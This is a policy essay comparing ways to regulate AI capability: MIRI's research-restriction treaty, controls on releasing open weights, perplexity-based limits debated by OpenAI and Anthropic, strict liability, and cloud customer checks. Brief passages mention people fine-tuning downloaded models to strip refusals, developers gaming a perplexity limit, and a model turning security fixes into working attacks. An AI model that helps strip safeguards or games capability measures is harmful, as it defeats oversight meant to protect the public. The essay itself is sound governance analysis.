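The attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 built from security fixes offer some support to both sides. Faster updates would have prevented them, which supports the argument for resilience. But the attacks were cheap, and the defenders' own fixes made them possible. MIRI's argument is most persuasive for threats to a population without immunity, because nobody can protect every person the way a software maker can repair every copy of a program.

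Which side is right therefore depends on the capability, but a single limit on computing speed treats all capabilities alike. Pilz and colleagues suggest that, besides preparing defences, governments may have to intervene directly to slow the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities.

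## Limiting research, models or uses instead of computing speed

A government that doesn't want to police home computers or let the limit loosen can regulate something other than computing speed. It could slow the research that lets small machines do the work of large ones, keep developers from publishing dangerous models, limit how capable a model may become, or hold people responsible for the systems they run. These rules apply mostly to companies, before a model gets onto anyone's own machine, and can do very little about a model that someone has already downloaded.

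### Slowing the research

An inference cap has to fall because software keeps improving, so slowing that improvement would slow the fall. MIRI put this idea at the centre of its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approves and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

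The treaty's training ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best single model in the *Intelligence per Watt* tests, took about 5 × 10^24 and fits on a 128 GB workstation. The treaty would prohibit training either model. In a post on its thresholds, MIRI says it chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. It also assumes that a treaty is a year or two away, and that by then 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now.

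Even a low threshold won't be enough for long if algorithms keep improving. MIRI assumes that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink at the same rate. If this continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and thinks doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

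MIRI's cluster limit would reach consumer machines much sooner than Aguirre's cap. Sixteen H100s do 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is only 40 times the speed of a top gaming card. The next table shows how long each limit would take to reach consumer machines if research restrictions reduced the efficiency factor to various levels, assuming machines still get 30% faster each year.

| Efficiency factor (g) | MIRI's cluster limit reaches a top gaming card | Aguirre's cap reaches a top gaming card | Aguirre's cap reaches a phone |
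|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 years | 6.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 2.7 years | 9.1 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 5.5 years | 19 years | 22 years |
| 1.1 | 10 years | 35 years | 42 years |
| 1 (no progress) | 14 years | 47 years | 57 years |

Even imperfect restrictions would help. Cutting g from 6 to 1.5 would keep Aguirre's cap from reaching gaming cards for about 13 more years.

MIRI wants to ban only research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt. Inspectors would check that each monitored training run used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

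Sudden discoveries would be harder to handle than steady progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 all at once. If restrictions had reduced g to 1.1, another discovery of that size would make every date in the table five and a half years earlier.

### Who does the research

MIRI expects the ban to be enforceable because few people can do this work, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services, as they do for research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

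This estimate is about a year old and counts only people, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes AI as increasingly building the next version of itself and proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs. Someone who could not invent a training method might soon be able to direct software agents that can, and would not be on any list of researchers. MIRI's post on thresholds anticipated part of this problem, warning that the research ban would be harder to verify if AI that can do AI research became widespread.

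AI researchers need chips, so inspectors could measure computing instead of counting researchers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat anything that uses little computing as negligible. That makes sense for a large laboratory, but researchers may need only small experiments to find a way to improve small models. A top gaming card would have to run continuously for more than nine months to do 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's monitoring threshold, so almost any experiment on a home computer would be legal. MIRI set the threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

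Inspectors also need to see things that companies want to hide. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. This concern would be much greater if China and the United States inspected each other's laboratories. To check that a company isn't using new algorithms, inspectors have to learn what its algorithms are. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan.

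The main objection to limiting research is that governments should not ban it, especially when it has many harmless uses. MIRI agrees that such bans are "normally a bad idea", but replies that AI improves through both computing and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. This is a strong reply for anyone who already supports an inference cap, because restricting tens of thousands of specialists intrudes less than restricting more than a billion phone owners. But limiting research works only if the limits can be enforced, and the more research AI can do, the more people a government would have to watch.

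The ban would not restrict existing models. MIRI concedes that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when people use it, governments would also have to control inference, which "would require more invasive measures". The plan therefore depends on stopping before anyone trains such a model. It may already be late for cyberattacks, because GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

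One reader of MIRI's post raised a harder case. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in about 27 hours and a gaming card in about three days, and no agency could enforce a limit low enough to prevent this. The reader concluded that a plan should avoid ever having to enforce such a limit, which is also the best argument for restricting the research early.

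### Stopping a model before anyone can download it

A government could also let developers train powerful models but control whether they publish the weights. Developers would test a model before publishing its weights, and a regulator could delay or forbid publication. Meanwhile, the developer could sell access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

The timing matters because published weights can't be taken back. Once a few thousand people have downloaded them, a ban mostly affects those who obey the law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that an AI capability is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread, and that an expensive new system creates pressure to use it and a temptation to steal or leak it. He would therefore rather stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Controlling release lets the system exist, so developers also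 have to protect the weights from thieves.

The best open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test. If a regulator waits to see what a commercial model can do before deciding whether a similar open one is safe, it has only those months to decide.

A fair test would also have to consider what a hostile expert could make the model do on the computers of several years from now. Amazon's Ergo currently needs a workstation with about 600 GB of fast memory, which hardly anyone has at home. But memory in consumer machines grew roughly tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and other developers can use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. People with a copy of a published model can also train it further to remove its refusals.

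American politics is moving towards more open models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies use these models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), but they also want American developers to offer open-weight alternatives. Those alternatives would reduce dependence on China while putting more capable models on private machines.

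The two chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

Replacing a model is easier than replacing a phone mast, but it still takes time. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant. DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have revealed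 their use. Investigators found out by asking the companies, but they have no comparable way to ask millions of private owners what they keep on their laptops.

The strongest objection to release controls is that they wouldn't work if only one country imposed them. MIRI estimates that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A ban on publishing American weights would achieve even less, because the best open-weight models are already Chinese. If China joined, the ban might work until the next-closest developer elsewhere caught up. For a halt in development, MIRI estimates that this would take a couple of years.

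The committees argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, American companies could slow open-weight development without China's agreement by preventing rivals from collecting their models' answers in bulk. This would not stop that development, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

Companies and hospitals also have good reasons to want weights they can run themselves. The committees accept that Airbnb's arrangement greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A rule allowing publication only of models below some level of danger would preserve much of this benefit, if someone could measure the danger.

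### A limit on capability

A limit on capability would not have to fall as software improves, because it applies to the finished model no matter how little computing the developer used. But regulators would need a measure of capability that developers accept and can't easily manipulate.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as the result of training one very good predictor on a huge collection of data. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. A tester gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p1, p2 and so on for N tokens, then

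loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better, and researchers often quote the loss under the name "log-perplexity".

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone, such as having a replacement for current methods that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects major new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but says, "I don't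 know what those capabilities will be."

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own program code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If developers set a limit 0.1 below their current lowest loss, they would reach it in four and a half years at the old rate and in less than eight months at the new one.

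Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, developed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

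### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model learns about solving scientific problems and writing code during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the developer rewards it for good answers. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

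OpenAI's models illustrate his first point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could still have built every reasoning model up to GPT-5.2.

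The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one company's system splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's into 1,300, and both models have a total loss of 700 on the passage. The first scores 0.70 per token and the second 0.54, so the second appears much closer to the limit even though both predict the passage equally well. Testers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

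Cheating would be harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could deliberately make its model slightly worse at predicting the test text while barely affecting its useful abilities. OpenAI's test text is also private, so other companies could use it only if OpenAI shared it, which would let them train on it. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough.

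In the proposal's defense, Pachocki never suggested using perplexity alone. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for slowing AI than computing, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently. The advantage over a falling cap is that a perplexity limit would already include those gains, at least in pretraining, and no agency would have to estimate g.

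### Would a perplexity limit affect a local model?

A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, probably wouldn't directly affect models that fit on a gaming card. Larger models generally predict text better, so these models would fall far short of a limit set near the frontier. Small models have improved mainly at reasoning, much of which they learn from larger models' answers and from reinforcement learning. They have barely improved at storing facts, which also help a model predict text. A 35-billion-parameter model now scores about as well as o3 on general tests, and a perplexity limit would have done little to prevent this.

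Kaplan's alternative of looking at more than loss would come closer, but only if the regulator ran its tests on small models as well as the leading ones. It can run them on any open-weight model without the developer's help. Pretraining loss would be harder to measure, because developers usually publish a model after reinforcement learning, which changes how it predicts ordinary text.

Either kind of limit could affect home computers indirectly. If the largest models stopped improving, the small ones that learn from them would eventually run out of better answers to copy. That would take a year or more at recent rates, and developers could still train small models for longer on difficult problems. Lorica adds, citing Anthropic's reply, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. Some of those methods would probably improve small models too.

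MIRI's more basic doubt about capability limits is that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be impossible to contain a dangerous one. A developer can stop training when the loss falls to an agreed figure, but nobody has worked out which dangerous abilities appear at which loss, so the developer wouldn't know whether it had stopped in time.

### Making operators answer for harm

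A rule on operators makes the people who build or run a model responsible for what it does, without restricting the model itself. Aguirre's liability rules for highly autonomous, general and capable systems take this approach. Liability is "strict", so victims need not prove carelessness, and "joint and several", so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who would then divide the cost among themselves. In the most serious cases, executives could face criminal charges.

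*Keep the Future Human* presents stronger liability for AI developers as a quick measure while slower regulation develops. Developers can already be liable for harm, so legislators would only have to clarify and strengthen existing law. A judge could also order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it caused harm. Aguirre expects that companies facing these legal risks would not build full AGI until they could make it controllable.

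Aguirre's exemption for passive systems, which answer questions without taking action, doesn't work well for open-weight models. A developer might publish a passive model that anyone can turn into an autonomous agent on their own computer, using free software that gives it tools and lets it run for hours. The developer can then argue that it released only a passive model. If courts accepted this, the developer would escape strict liability. Otherwise, almost any capable open-weight model would expose its developer to enormous claims, and few companies would publish one.

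This is the main objection to strict liability from supporters of open models. Aguirre would reply that strict liability puts the cost of the risk on those who create it, and that developers can avoid it by showing that a system is weak, narrow or safe. That is fair for a large company, but less so for a university group that can't afford to produce a safety case. The reply also depends on the developer having assets that a court can reach, and a judgment against a foreign laboratory with no business in the victim's country may be worth nothing.

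Strict liability works even less well against a private person running a model at home, because someone with modest savings can't pay for a damaged power grid. Criminal penalties may deter careless people, but they are less likely to deter an attacker, who already expects to break the law. For home use, strict liability therefore works mainly by discouraging the developer from publishing the model, and it does nothing about copies that people already have.

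### Customer checks by cloud hosts

Someone who needs more computing than they have at home usually rents it from a data centre. The host could verify customers' identities, ask large customers what they are using the computing for, and refuse suspicious ones, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. A rule on inference would also have to cover domestic customers, and would apply more to running models than to training them.

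These checks would catch people who are in a hurry. A rented cluster of 1,000 H100s could do the computing for one of o3's puzzles in about 17 minutes, while a top gaming card would take 29 days. Someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once therefore has a strong reason to use a host, and the host can see how much they rent.

As home computers and software improve, fewer people will need a host. With g = 6, a top gaming card could do the work of today's 1,000-H100 cluster after 3.8 years, and with g = 3 after 5.7 years. Customer checks would therefore lose their effect as quickly as a cap, but they wouldn't interfere with home computers in the meantime. Slower research would keep the checks useful for longer, as it would a cap.

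Companies that sell access to closed models can make the same checks. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, anyone who fails the check has to wait until an open-weight model has it too. The wait would be longer if governments also controlled the release of weights. The checks could also lengthen it by making it harder to copy a closed model's answers in bulk to train an open-weight one.

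The objection to customer checks is that they invade the privacy of many honest users, while a determined attacker can use a false identity or a host in another country. Setting the threshold for checks high enough to exclude ordinary chats would address much of the privacy concern, but an attacker could then stay under it by splitting the work among many accounts. To detect this, hosts would have to share information about customers, which would bring back the privacy problem.

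### What works when the operator is at home

The next table considers a private person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and rents nothing.

| Measure | Effect on models they could download later | Effect on a model they already have |
|---|---|---|
| Research restrictions | Models improve more slowly | None |
| Control of release | Keeps dangerous models away, if all leading developers comply | None |
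| Perplexity limit | Indirect, through the larger models that small ones copy | None |
| Strict liability | Discourages developers from publishing | Victims can sue the owner, but will rarely recover much |
| Customer checks | Makes it harder for developers to copy closed models | None, unless the owner rents more computing |

Controlling the release of models has the largest direct effect on home users, but it needs the most cooperation between countries. Research restrictions affect all the other options, because they determine how quickly a model with a given ability becomes small enough to run on a home computer.

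Once a model is on someone's disk, the remaining option is to regulate what the owner does with it. Hacking and making weapons are crimes whether or not the criminal used AI. Governments can also put checks on the things an attacker needs besides a computer. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing which software the customer used. This works for biological attacks because they need physical materials, but someone attacking a computer network may need only a laptop and an internet connection.
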